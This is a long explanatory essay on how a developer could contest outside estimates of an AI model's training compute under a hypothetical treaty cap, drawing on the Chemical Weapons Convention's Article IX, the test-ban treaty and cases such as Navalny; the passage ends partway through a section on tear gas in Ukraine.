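# How an accused AI developer can answer a forensic compute finding before an inspection

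## What a forensic compute finding claims

A forensic compute finding is an outside estimate of how much computation a developer used to train an AI model. Analysts derive it from the finished model, and it conflicts with the figure the developer reported. Such findings would matter most under an international agreement that caps the computation used to train a single model. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can ask another to explain a doubtful situation and can also demand an on-site inspection. An AI agreement could adopt a similar procedure. The state that raises the doubt (the requesting state) would put a formal question to the state with jurisdiction over the developer (the responding state), which would have to answer by a deadline before any inspectors were sent. No AI agreement with such a procedure is in force, but researchers already make these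 estimates and publish their methods and errors. The answers open to an accused developer depend largely on which parts of an estimate analysts measured and which they guessed.

### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Training a language model means running large amounts of text through a network and adjusting the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that chips use for decimals. FLOP per second, which is easily confused with FLOP, measures speed rather than an amount of compute. The research group Epoch AI keeps a large public database of AI models. Its *Estimation* counts a multiplication fused with an addition as two FLOP, and counts an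 operation on short, imprecise numbers the same as one on long, precise numbers.

In 2020 OpenAI trained an image model, iGPT-L, with the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. That chip peaks at 125 trillion operations per second, so if it averaged about 30% of its peak, the run took 8.1×10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6×10^26 FLOP, more than 50,000 times as much.

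Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but they regulate compute because it is easier to count and tracks capability reasonably well. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks" (Epoch AI, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers treaties that forbid training runs above a FLOP threshold, and acknowledges that no single metric is perfect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for an international halt to advanced AI development, describes compute as a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for capabilities in its *Summary* of ways to verify such a halt.

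Compute also leaves physical traces. Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to detect an illegal training run or data center, including satellite images, power consumption, customs records, whistleblowers and chips that report their own use. None of the ten involves examining the trained model. A forensic finding adds evidence from the model itself, which a state can gather without anyone's permission if the developer has released the model.

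Training compute is a proxy for capability, with well-known exceptions. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had seen, yet evaluators did not judge it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer, mentions the suspicion that xAI lacked the other companies' better methods. Conversely, GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but still beat it at tasks like coding and search. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had learned to get far more out of post-training, the training that follows pretraining on raw text. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold at the same performance.

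Lawmakers can tolerate these exceptions. A threshold is useful to them if big runs usually produce capable models, and the developer of a disappointing big run just has some extra paperwork. An analyst who infers a big run from a capable model needs the stronger premise that the developer could not have reached this capability with a small run. GPT-5 is a counterexample to a crude version of that premise, since anyone who used the two OpenAI models' abilities to rank their compute would have got the order wrong.

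### What a developer declares

A declaration is a report that a state makes to the agreement's secretariat (its permanent technical staff) on behalf of a developer. It names a model and gives the amount of compute that went into it, called the declared figure. The gap is the forensic estimate divided by the declared figure, and any explanation has to account for it.

The developer knows how many chips it used, for how long, and how close to peak speed they ran, so it can calculate its compute with the same short multiplication that gave the iGPT-L figure. Outsiders rarely have these numbers. To estimate the compute used in GPT-4.5's final training run, Epoch AI relied on outside evidence, including satellite imagery of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the two low figures and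 then the two high ones gives a range of 3.6 million to 16.5 million chip-days, a 4.6-fold spread that doesn't include uncertainty about how close to peak speed the chips ran. This method also needs evidence about buildings and dates, which a copy of the model doesn't contain. Analysts who have only the model can estimate compute from its size or its abilities.

### Working from the model's size

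The usual shortcut for estimating a language model's training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training run, and then by six. If the developer has published the weights (the parameters themselves), anyone can count them exactly and see the architecture. But the downloaded files don't include the number of training tokens, so analysts assume it was about the same as for similar models.

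Models of similar size can differ a great deal in training compute. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, contains a table of estimates made with this same shortcut. It lists 3-billion-parameter models that saw anywhere from 1 trillion to 15 trillion tokens, which puts their training compute between 1.8×10^22 and 2.7×10^23 FLOP. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model saw 36 trillion. If an analyst knows the exact size of a 3-billion-parameter model and guesses about 4 trillion tokens, the geometric middle of the 1-to-15-trillion range, the estimate can still be off by a factor of almost 4 in either direction. Practitioners make this kind of guess openly. *Limite 1B* (2026) plots Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models by assuming the token count that Alibaba had reported for the previous generation, and labels the resulting figures "an estimate, not a measured total".

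If the developer offers the model only as an online service, analysts have to estimate its size as well. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) does this with obscure facts. A model can work out the answer to a reasoning puzzle, but it has to store a fact like the founding year of a minor museum, and each parameter holds roughly 2 to 4 bits of fact. Li asked 93 models of known size 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity, fitted a line relating score to size, and used the line to estimate the sizes of closed models. When Li left out each known model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of predictions fell within a factor of 3. The 90% band extends a factor of about 3.2 in either direction.

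Li's line puts Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at roughly 490 billion parameters, seven times its actual size, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout at 18 billion when it has 109 billion. The Scout estimate is probably low because the model often declines to answer, and a refusal scores the same as ignorance. A developer could exploit this by training a model to say "I don't know" more often. Mixture-of-experts models add another uncertainty because each token passes through only part of the network. The compute shortcut needs the size of the active part, but Li found that factual knowledge follows total size, so an analyst must guess the ratio between them. Even without that guess, error factors of 3.2 for size and 4 for tokens combine to a factor of about 6 either way, if the two errors are independent.

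Researchers have become quite good at inferring parts of a model's history from its weights, but those parts do not include how much training happened.

- Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, recover the mixture of subjects in a model's fine-tuning data, fine-tuning being a short extra round of training on a narrower dataset. They compare the fine-tuned model with the base model it started from and measure which kinds of text would have pushed the parameters in the direction they moved. On BERT, a small older language model, their estimated proportions were off by 0.046 on average, and on GPT-2 by 0.104. The output is a set of proportions, and doubling the whole dataset would leave those proportions the same.
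- Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, pick out public documents that would train the base model into something close to the released one. They assume that they already know the number of training steps, so the amount of training is an input to their method.
- Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, predict which classes of images a model learned from, with 97% accuracy on one architecture and 79% on the hardest of four. Their method works within families of models that share a starting point.

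None of these methods produces a token count, let alone a FLOP figure. They also concern fine-tuning, where there is a known starting point to compare against, while a dispute over a cap would mostly concern pretraining, the huge earlier run that starts from random weights. The size-based estimate therefore rests on an assumption about training data that published methods cannot confirm from the weights.

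Epoch AI's error classes give a sense of how large the total error may be. Its staff attach a 90% range of a factor of 3 either way to estimates where developers have reported the details, a factor of 10 where staff must fill in something ambiguous, and a factor of about 31 where they rely on plausible ranges for key quantities that nobody has reported. An estimate for a large model with public weights and an undisclosed token count seems to belong in the middle class. Errors can push an estimate in either direction. The *Limite 1B* figures leave out the developers' own reinforcement learning, a form of post-training by trial and reward, and any analyst who also omits it will get too low an estimate. Until about September 2024 the omission mattered little for most language models, because pretraining took a hundred times more compute than post-training, but it matters more now.

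### Working from what the model can do

Analysts can also compare the model's abilities with those of models whose training compute they know. Epoch AI collects scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics, science or coding. For each benchmark, it plots the known models' scores against their training compute and fits an S-shaped curve, flat at the bottom where the test is too hard and at the top where it is too easy. It then finds the accused model's score on each curve and reads off the compute that would normally produce it. The estimate is the median across all the benchmarks.

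The method needs no access to weights. Its error was measured by hiding the known compute of several models, one at a time, and estimating it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with unusually little compute. The method gave 4.6×10^24 FLOP, and the true figure was 1.0×10^24. Five of the seven estimates in the published table were too high. An accused developer will surely point that out, though seven cases are too few to establish a bias.

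Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because that extra computation raises their scores without a matching increase in training compute. This excludes most of today's leading models. Models also specialise, so an analyst who relied on coding tests would infer a different amount of compute from one who relied on mathematics tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to a single scale, on which a model's expected score depends only on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The fit is good overall, but Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their general level predicts and worse on a visual one. Epoch AI now runs a public index on the same principle. In September 2026, the index had OpenAI's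 GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

The largest problem is that algorithmic efficiency keeps improving, as better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed to reach the same capability. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, found published estimates of the rate from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess was about 10 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times a year for the narrower case of matching a capability that an earlier model has already reached. The rate matters because the reference models are always older than the accused one. If they are six months older, the method will overstate the accused model's compute by a factor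 of 3.2 at 10 times a year, or 7.7 at 60 times a year. To limit this error, Epoch AI's researchers use only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. They also declined to estimate Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because its later release would have made the estimate too high.

Distillation lowers the apparent compute for a different reason. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, while using 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Whether the teacher's compute should count toward the student's total is an open question, which Epoch AI raised but did not answer in its piece on GPT-5. An analyst who knows only the student's test scores infers a compute total close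 to the teacher's.

As a result, it is often unclear whether a model near a threshold is above or below it. In its mid-2025 survey, Epoch AI estimated that 33 models were above 10^25 FLOP and that another 22 were probably below it, though it could not confidently rule them out.

### The assumptions inside a finding

Whoever presents a forensic estimate as evidence of a breach is relying on several assumptions, and a developer can contest each of them.

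1. The analysts and the developer counted the same work. They may differ over whether reinforcement learning belongs in the total, or the generation of synthetic data, or the compute that went into an earlier model which the developer then trained further.
2. The model saw about as much data as comparable models. Only the size-based estimate depends on this, and the developer has the true number.
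3. The developer's methods and data were about as efficient as those behind the reference models. The capability-based estimate stands or falls with this.
4. The model acquired its abilities in its own training, and did not take them over cheaply from a stronger teacher.
5. The benchmark scores reflect what training put into the model. Long reasoning at the time of answering can inflate them, and so can a developer who tunes a model to the tests.
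6. The error range that analysts measured on known models also holds for this one. Epoch AI's largest hidden model had used 3.8×10^25 FLOP, so a finding about a run above 10^26 extends the method beyond the scale at which those researchers checked it. The known models are also ones whose compute developers chose to reveal, with no reason to mislead anybody about their size.

An analyst who estimates compute from both a model's performance and its parameter count can leave the developer fewer explanations. Better algorithms would explain why the model scores well for its compute, but not why its parameter count also suggests a large run. The developer would also have to say that the model was trained on unusually little data, a specific claim that its training logs should confirm. A disagreement over counting rules, however, could explain both estimates.

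### A worked example

The following case and its numbers are invented. An agreement caps training compute at 10^26 FLOP per model. A state declares that one of its developers trained a model with 6×10^25 FLOP, which is under the cap. The developer releases the model, and analysts in another country estimate that it took 4×10^26 FLOP, an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way. Their range runs from about 1.3×10^26 to 1.2×10^27 FLOP, all above the cap. Their central estimate is about 6.7 times the declared figure.

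The developer does not have to explain all of that. If it shows that the analysts overstated the compute by some factor, for whatever reason, their whole range moves down by that factor, and several things happen at factors well below 6.7.

| Overstatement the developer can show | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | The low end of the range reaches the cap, so the finding no longer rules out compliance |
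| 2.2 | The low end reaches the declared figure, so the finding no longer contradicts the declaration |
| 4 | The central estimate reaches the cap |
| 6.7 | The central estimate equals the declared figure |

The second row matters most in a first exchange of questions and answers, because an explanation that lowers the estimate by a factor of 2.2 is enough to bring the declared figure to the edge of the error range. It does not clear the developer, since the central estimate would still be 1.8×10^26, nearly twice the cap. If the factor of 3 is a 90% range, as in Epoch AI's classes, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, accepting the explanation raises the chance that the true figure was at or under the cap from about 2% to about 19%. These percentages assume that the rest of the finding is sound, and they don't account for what the requesting state already believed about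 the developer's honesty.

The factor of 3 favors the accusers. Epoch AI uses that range only for models whose developers have reported details, and its interval for capability-based estimates extends to a factor of 5.0. With a factor of 5, the low end of the analysts' range would be 8×10^25 FLOP, which is under the cap even without an explanation from the developer.

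## The clarification steps of Article IX

A forensic compute finding gives a government grounds for suspicion, with a margin of error, and the government would normally start by asking for an explanation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, has had rules for such requests since it came into force in 1997. In the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, paragraphs 1 to 7 of Article IX cover requests for an explanation, and paragraphs 8 to 25 cover inspections.

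The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the treaty. Every member state sits in its Conference, and 41 at a time sit on its Executive Council (the council). A Director-General heads the OPCW's Technical Secretariat (the secretariat). According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, for most decisions of substance.

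### Asking the other state directly

Paragraph 1 sets a general duty to consult and cooperate. Under paragraph 2, a state that doubts another's compliance can send it a formal clarification request, which the other state must answer as soon as possible and within 10 days. The requesting state does not have to present evidence at this point. It only has to believe that the matter causes a doubt, and the matter can be merely "ambiguous". A state could therefore send a request even over an estimate whose error range reaches below the cap.

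The answer must contain "information sufficient to answer the doubt or concern raised", together with an explanation of how the information resolves the matter. A responding state that merely repeated its declared figure would supply neither. A mass of training logs would not be enough without an explanation of what they meant, and a claim that the developer had found much more efficient methods would need supporting evidence. A full answer would have to show which of the analysts' assumptions the records contradict and how much correcting them lowers the estimate.

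The convention assigns no one to decide whether an answer is sufficient. The next stage depends on whether the requesting state "deems the clarification to be inadequate", so in practice the accuser judges the answer. This is difficult for an innocent developer, whose government may be answering a rival that does not want to be satisfied. A careful answer can still help, because other governments with less at stake may read it later.

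A direct request also offers privacy. Paragraph 2 does not oblige either state to tell the council about the exchange, so a developer's token counts and training methods need to reach only one foreign government. The paragraph also lets any two states agree on inspections or "any other procedures" between themselves. A responding state could therefore volunteer more than documents, such as a visit or a technical test.

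### Going through the council

A state that prefers not to ask the other state directly, or is dissatisfied with the answer, can turn to the council. Under paragraph 3 it can ask for relevant information that the council already holds. Under paragraph 4 it can have the council obtain an answer from the other state, a process with more and shorter deadlines.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
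| Direct request (paragraph 2) | The responding state answers | 10 days after the request |
| Request through the council (4a) | The council forwards it through the Director-General | 24 hours after receipt |
| First answer (4b) | The responding state answers the council | 10 days after receipt |
| Return of the answer (4c) | The council passes it to the requesting state | 24 hours after receipt |
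| Further clarification (4d) | The council asks again if the requesting state wants it to | None |
| Expert group (4e) | The Director-General sets one up if the council calls for it | None |
| Special session of the council (4f) | The requesting state asks for it | None |
| Special session of the Conference (7) | The requesting state asks for it, with support from a third of the members | After 60 days, or earlier if the state considers the matter urgent |

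The requesting state should have its first answer 12 days after writing to the council. That leaves 48 of the 60 days for the steps that have no deadlines of their own. The 60 days start when the state writes to the council, so time spent on a direct exchange does not count towards them. A state that waited the full 10 days for an answer to a direct request and then immediately wrote to the council would reach the 60-day mark 70 days after making the direct request.

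The council must forward a request, but it "may" also call on the Director-General to form an expert group from the secretariat's staff, or from outside if the secretariat lacks suitable people. The group examines "all available information and data relevant to the situation", but subparagraph 4(e) gives it no right to enter a site or demand new records. It then sends the council a factual report. The US analysis interprets "factual" as "non-judgmental", and notes that the report has no deadline but would have to arrive within the 60 days to be of much use. For a compute finding, such a group could do a lot using documents alone. It could repeat the analysts' arithmetic, replace their guess at the token count with the developer's figure, and report the resulting range without accusing anyone.

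A requesting state that is still unsatisfied can call a special session of the council. States involved in the dispute can take part even if they are not council members, and the council may recommend any measure it thinks appropriate. The Conference can do the same at its own special session.

None of these steps has to end in a ruling on whether the answer was true. According to the US analysis, the council's general powers are a mandate to deal with concerns about compliance, "as opposed to actually deciding" whether a state has complied. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024), a study from the London verification research group VERTIC, instead treats the council as the body that ultimately determines non-compliance. The convention's wording allows either reading. The council must consult the states involved and may ask one of them to put things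 right by a set date. If that state fails to do so, the Conference can restrict or suspend its rights under the convention. Paragraphs 1 to 7 contain no automatic penalty for a late or evasive answer.

Under paragraph 5, the accused state can ask the council to help clear up any situation that has raised a concern about its compliance. The US analysis describes this as a right of a state that has received a clarification request, but the treaty text has no such condition. In the worked example, the responding state could go to the council on the day the foreign analysts published their estimate, before it received a formal question. It might well want to do so, to show the council the developer's records before the accusation hardened.

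Going to the council is less private because paragraph 6 requires the council to tell all member states about a request for clarification. The paragraph covers only the request, so the answer does not automatically go to everyone.

The secretariat can also start the process. If its own verification work raises doubts about a state's compliance, its staff first consult that state, and they must inform the council if the consultation doesn't resolve the doubts. An AI agreement could work the same way if its secretariat made its own compute estimates from released models. The developer would then first discuss a finding with technicians instead of a rival government.

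### The right to inspect anyway

A state that suspects a breach can skip all of this. Under paragraph 8, any member can request a challenge inspection, an on-site inspection of any place under another member's jurisdiction or control, to settle a question of possible non-compliance. Paragraph 2 tells states that they "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to clear a matter up by exchanging information, but the same sentence preserves the right to request an inspection. The US analysis draws the plain conclusion that a state need not exhaust consultation first. Nor does an inspection request have to mention consultation. The convention's Verification Annex, which contains the detailed inspection rules, lists what a request must include:

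- the state to inspect and the point of entry;
- the size and type of the site;
- the concern, the treaty provisions involved and "all appropriate information" behind it;
- the name of any observer.

The result of a clarification request is not on the list.

The inspected state cannot refuse the inspection. Only the council can stop it, by a three-quarter majority of all its members (31 of 41) within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The two states in dispute cannot take part in the decision, so if both sit on the council, nine abstentions among the other 39 members are enough to let the inspection go ahead. According to the US analysis, the rule was a compromise. Some developing countries feared abuse and wanted the council to decide whether each inspection should take place, while the United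 States and others wanted inspections to be automatic. The result is much closer to the American position.

The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. It then has up to 108 hours to let them inside the perimeter, and the inspection lasts 84 hours, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the compilation of US agencies' rules. If the 84 hours start when the inspectors enter, the whole process can end eight and a half days after the notice, which is less than the 10 days the state would have had to answer a clarification request.

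So a state in a hurry has little reason to request clarification first, unless it lacks something that an inspection requires. A compute finding would often leave it without a location. The requesting state must designate the inspection site as specifically as it can, with a diagram and geographic coordinates if possible, but a released model doesn't identify the building where the developer trained it. Without satellite images, power data or an informant, the state would have no address to give the Director-General. A clarification request needs no address, and the state can reasonably use one to ask where the training took place.

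Article IX also mildly deters careless requests. States must refrain from unfounded ones, and after an inspection the council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right. If it did, the council considers whether that state should bear some of the cost. But according to the US analysis, the phrase "all appropriate information" leaves a state free to withhold sensitive intelligence, so an accused developer could face an inspection over an estimate whose method it had never seen.

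### The test-ban treaty's faster version

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, uses much of this design. Its negotiators considered the chemical convention a useful model, according to Chalmers and Wingo, but they changed the timing and, more importantly, the link between explanation and inspection. The treaty will not enter into force until all 44 named states have ratified it, so nobody has yet used its formal procedure.

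In the text published by the CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing to run the test-ban treaty, a state that receives a direct request for clarification has 48 hours to answer. If the request goes through the treaty's executive council, the council has up to 24 hours to forward it, the state has 48 to answer, and the council has 24 to pass the answer back. That makes at most 96 hours, compared with 12 days under the chemical convention. The test-ban treaty sets a lower standard for the answer. The state must provide "the clarification", but the information does not have to be sufficient, and the state does not have to explain how it resolves the matter. The council must also send the request and any response to all the other members. An accused developer would get more time and privacy under the chemical rules, but would have to give a better answer.

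The negotiators argued for three years about whether clarification should be compulsory. Chalmers and Wingo, drawing on a history of the talks, report that some delegations wanted it to come before an inspection "as a rule". These delegations wanted a technical or scientific advisory group to examine the accused state's answer before the council considered any inspection. Israel, India and Pakistan were among those who wanted a compulsory first step. Opponents worried about delay, since an underground explosion leaves traces that soon fade. Others thought clarification could run alongside the council's deliberations, and some proposed dropping the separate section on it. According to an internal summary from shortly before the end of the talks, most delegations accepted a mandatory process if it did not unduly delay the council or the inspection, while a few still insisted that it come first.

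A council that hears from the accused state before it votes will make fewer mistakes, but if this delays the inspection until the evidence is gone, the inspectors will find nothing. The concern about delay applies only partly to training compute. Records of a training run don't decay like short-lived radioactive gases, but someone can delete them, and a clarification request warns the people who would want to.

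The final text is a compromise. As in the chemical convention, states "should, whenever possible" try to clear the matter up before requesting an inspection. A state that requests one must report the results of any clarification, or explain to the council members whose votes it needs why it did not seek any. *Article IV*, a US commentary on the treaty hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, treats clarification as legally separate from inspection and never compulsory for the requesting state.

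The accused state gets a chance to explain in any case. As soon as an inspection request arrives, the Director-General must seek clarification from the state that would be inspected, which has 72 hours to respond. The council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. Because the Director-General has up to six hours to pass the request on, an answer that takes the full 72 hours might reach the council only 18 hours before its deadline. According to FAS's commentary, this timing is meant to discourage stalling, since the council might approve an inspection before a slow answer arrives, even if a prompt answer would have prevented it. The requesting state can withdraw its request if the answer satisfies it.

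An inspection needs the approval of 30 of the council's 51 members. The test-ban negotiators called this a "green light" rule, and chose it over the "red light" rule in the chemical convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The accused state's explanation matters far more under the green-light rule, because 22 members can block the inspection by not voting for it, whether they find the explanation convincing or prefer to stay out of the quarrel.

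| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a direct answer | 10 days | 48 hours |
| Must an inspection request account for clarification? | No | Yes, with the results or a reason for skipping it |
| Does an inspection request trigger a new chance to explain? | No | Yes, within 72 hours |
| Council vote | 31 of 41 to stop an inspection | 30 of 51 to approve one |
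| Time for the vote | 12 hours | 96 hours |

The test-ban treaty also requires a requesting state to disclose more. The request must contain all the data it is based on, and must give the estimated place and time of the suspected explosion with the possible margin of error. A request about a model's training compute could likewise include the estimate, its error range and the underlying calculations. A developer that could see these would know which assumption to challenge. The test-ban treaty also has firmer penalties for frivolous or abusive requests. The council can make the requesting state pay for the secretariat's preparations, and can temporarily suspend that state's right to request inspections or to sit on the council.

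Nobody has defined when clarification is not "possible" under the compromise, or how much work counts as "every effort". In 2002 a working group of the treaty's Preparatory Commission began drafting guidelines and template letters for clarification, but it shelved the work a year later and has not resumed it. Among other states, Israel, India and Pakistan still need to ratify the treaty, and the old objections of these three could return if they decide to join.

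### How the question reaches a company

Article IX binds states, but a private firm often has the information that would settle a doubt. The owner of a chemical plant holds its production records, just as an AI developer holds its training logs. A government that has promised to answer within 10 days therefore needs a way to get those records from a company that is not a party to the treaty.

The United States does this by regulation. Under 15 CFR 717.1, *Clarification procedures* (eCFR, as of June 2026), when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives a request for clarification under Article IX, it can send an official written request to any person or facility subject to the US chemical weapons regulations. The recipient must provide "any relevant information required to respond" within five working days, whether the question came from another state directly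 or through the OPCW.

Five working days normally take up a full calendar week, so the government has only three of its 10 days to find the right company, write to it, check its reply and prepare an answer. If BIS took more than three days to send its letter, a company that replied on its last permitted day would make the United States late. The rule eases this a little by requiring BIS to contact the company as early as practicable before sending the official request. That warning probably helps the company more than the five days do, because it can start collecting records while officials are still drafting the request.

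The company gives its information to BIS and has no direct duty to the foreign government. It must provide whatever BIS needs for the reply, so how much it hands over depends on what the foreign government asked. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would reveal little in answering a narrow question about one model's token count, but a broad question about how the model became so capable could require it to disclose some of its most valuable research. The existing rule covers only people and facilities under the chemical regulations, so a state that joined an AI agreement would need a new rule for its developers.

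For the test-ban treaty, New Zealand's *Nuclear-Test-Ban Act 1999* lets the Secretary, the official in charge, demand information by written notice from any person the Secretary considers capable of giving information relevant to a clarification that New Zealand owes another state. This power is broader than the American rule, which covers only an industry that the government already regulates. The breadth would be useful in a dispute over compute, where a cloud provider or chip supplier might hold the best evidence instead of the developer. The American allowance of five working days could not work under the test-ban treaty, because the state's own 48 hours would run out first.

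## What happened when states were asked to explain

When governments have formally asked one another to explain a suspected breach of the chemical weapons treaty, the answers have mostly come on time but have not satisfied the governments that asked. The known cases where clarification worked are harder to document because they involved private questions about smaller matters.

### Questions asked in private

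The United Kingdom's *Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), a paper for the treaty's first review conference, describes how British officials checked other states' declarations. They read the declarations closely, compared them with published information, and looked for inconsistencies. For example, a state might have declared making a quantity of a chemical agent that did not match the quantity it declared putting into weapons, or it might have declared receiving chemical weapons from a supplier that had not declared sending any.

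The officials then sent written questions to several states. The states generally replied in writing, and in most cases the two sides also met. Some states submitted a revised declaration, and some invited the British to visit the facility. In other cases the officials accepted that they would never be fully sure, because accurate information about past activities no longer existed. The UK deliberately kept these exchanges informal and confidential and did not invoke Article IX. It found that a state's willingness to talk openly sometimes eased the concern by itself. The UK had also answered other states' questions about the conversion and destruction of its own former chemical weapons plants.

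This is one government's account of its own diplomacy, and it includes no names and no count of successes. Those omissions are hard to avoid because, as Chalmers and Wingo note, success in these cases depends on discretion. States could also settle these doubts without disgrace, because correcting an old inventory is embarrassing but doesn't amount to a confession. A compute dispute would be similar if the developer had left some training runs out of its total and the corrected figure was still under the cap. If the corrected figure were over the cap, the responding state could not revise its declaration without admitting a breach, and private questions would probably achieve much less. The British cases with missing archives resemble that of a developer that has deleted its training logs.

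Private methods have a poor record on larger accusations. In 1991 the United States and the United Kingdom accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and in 1992 they agreed with Russia on rounds of site visits. The visits produced evidence of past Soviet violations, but the arrangement had collapsed by 1995. Chalmers and Wingo attribute the collapse to unresolved questions, Russian counter-allegations and Russia's insistence on equal access to American and British sites.

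In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England with a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed in the Soviet Union. The UK asked Russia through ordinary diplomatic channels to disclose its Novichok programme and explain how the agent had reached England. Russia replied that it had declared and destroyed all its chemical weapons. It also complained that the UK should have invoked Article IX formally and supplied "material evidence", and India and Iran also called for a formal procedure. The UK and its allies imposed sanctions and expelled Russian diplomats.

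### The Navalny requests

Alexei Navalny, a Russian opposition politician, fell ill in Russia in August 2020 and was soon moved to a Berlin hospital. A German military laboratory identified a Novichok agent. Laboratories in France and Sweden confirmed the finding, as did the OPCW.

Russia, the suspect, used Article IX first. On 23 September it gave Germany ten days to hand over everything it had on the case, including test results and biological samples, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*. Germany replied on 2 October.

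A year later, on 5 October 2021, the UK sent Russia a request on behalf of 45 states. They asked what Russia had done about the incident, what it had found, what it planned to do next, and where its planned cooperation with the OPCW stood, including a visit by the organisation's experts. They did not ask whether the Russian state had carried out the poisoning. Chalmers and Wingo see this as an opening for Russia to disown the attack. But to really answer the four questions, Russia would have had to concede that someone had used a chemical weapon on its soil, which it was unwilling to do.

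Russia answered in two days, with 231 pages of attachments. The Russian Federation's *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2021), dated 7 October, passed the material to the UK and asked the OPCW to publish it. The attachments included previously confidential correspondence with Germany, France, Sweden and the OPCW. Russia questioned whether Novichok was involved. It also sent the accusing states its own questions, due by 16 October, and complained that France and Sweden had never answered its earlier ones.

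The United Kingdom (2021) told the other members that Russia had "made no attempt to answer the four questions". In a second *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2021), dated 2 November, Russia accepted that the replies it received from the UK, Germany, France and Sweden on 18 October had arrived on time, but called them "bereft of substance". In another note to the UK, the Russian Federation (2021) quoted the convention's requirement that an answer contain enough information to resolve the doubt, the same requirement the UK had accused Russia of ignoring.

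Some of Russia's questions were plainly a distraction, such as who had accompanied Navalny on the flight to Berlin, but others concerned the evidence. Russia asked for the exact chemical composition of the substance, which the public version of the OPCW's report omitted. Russia said Germany had insisted on the omission. It also asked for video of OPCW staff taking the samples, and argued that it could not complete its inquiry without such material. The UK replied that Russian doctors had treated Navalny first and could have taken samples themselves. That is a strong answer to the claim that Russia could not investigate, but it doesn't explain why an accused state should accept a laboratory result that omits the substance's composition. A government that presents a forensic compute finding but keeps its calculations secret would give the accused side the same excuse.

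The two sides also failed to agree on a joint test. Russia proposed that its specialists and OPCW experts examine the remaining samples together at an OPCW-certified Russian laboratory in St Petersburg, using OPCW equipment. Russia said the OPCW's leadership refused on "fabricated pretexts", while the UK accused Russia of blocking the experts' visit. A joint test of an AI model could fail in the same way, with both sides accepting the idea but neither accepting the other's premises.

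Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024 with the questions still open. In February 2026 the foreign ministers of the UK, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands announced that laboratories had found another toxin, epibatidine, in samples from his body. Their governments wrote to the OPCW's Director-General "to inform him of this Russian breach" (German Federal Foreign Office, 2026). After more than five years, the accusers were asserting a breach instead of asking about one. Russia rejected the finding in a note to the OPCW, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*, and maintains that Navalny died of natural causes. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank critical of Moscow, concludes that Russia has faced no meaningful penalty through the OPCW.

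### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use riot control agents such as tear gas but forbids their use as a method of warfare. On 2 May 2023, the evening news on Russian state television showed Russian forces dropping gas from drones to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their positions, and mentioned tear gas grenades. Germany raised the broadcast at the OPCW's Executive Council in July and got no answer. On 9 October, Germany and six other states sent Russia two formal questions. The first was whether Russian forces had used riot control agents in combat in Ukraine. The second was how Russia explained the broadcast and whether anyone had investigated it.

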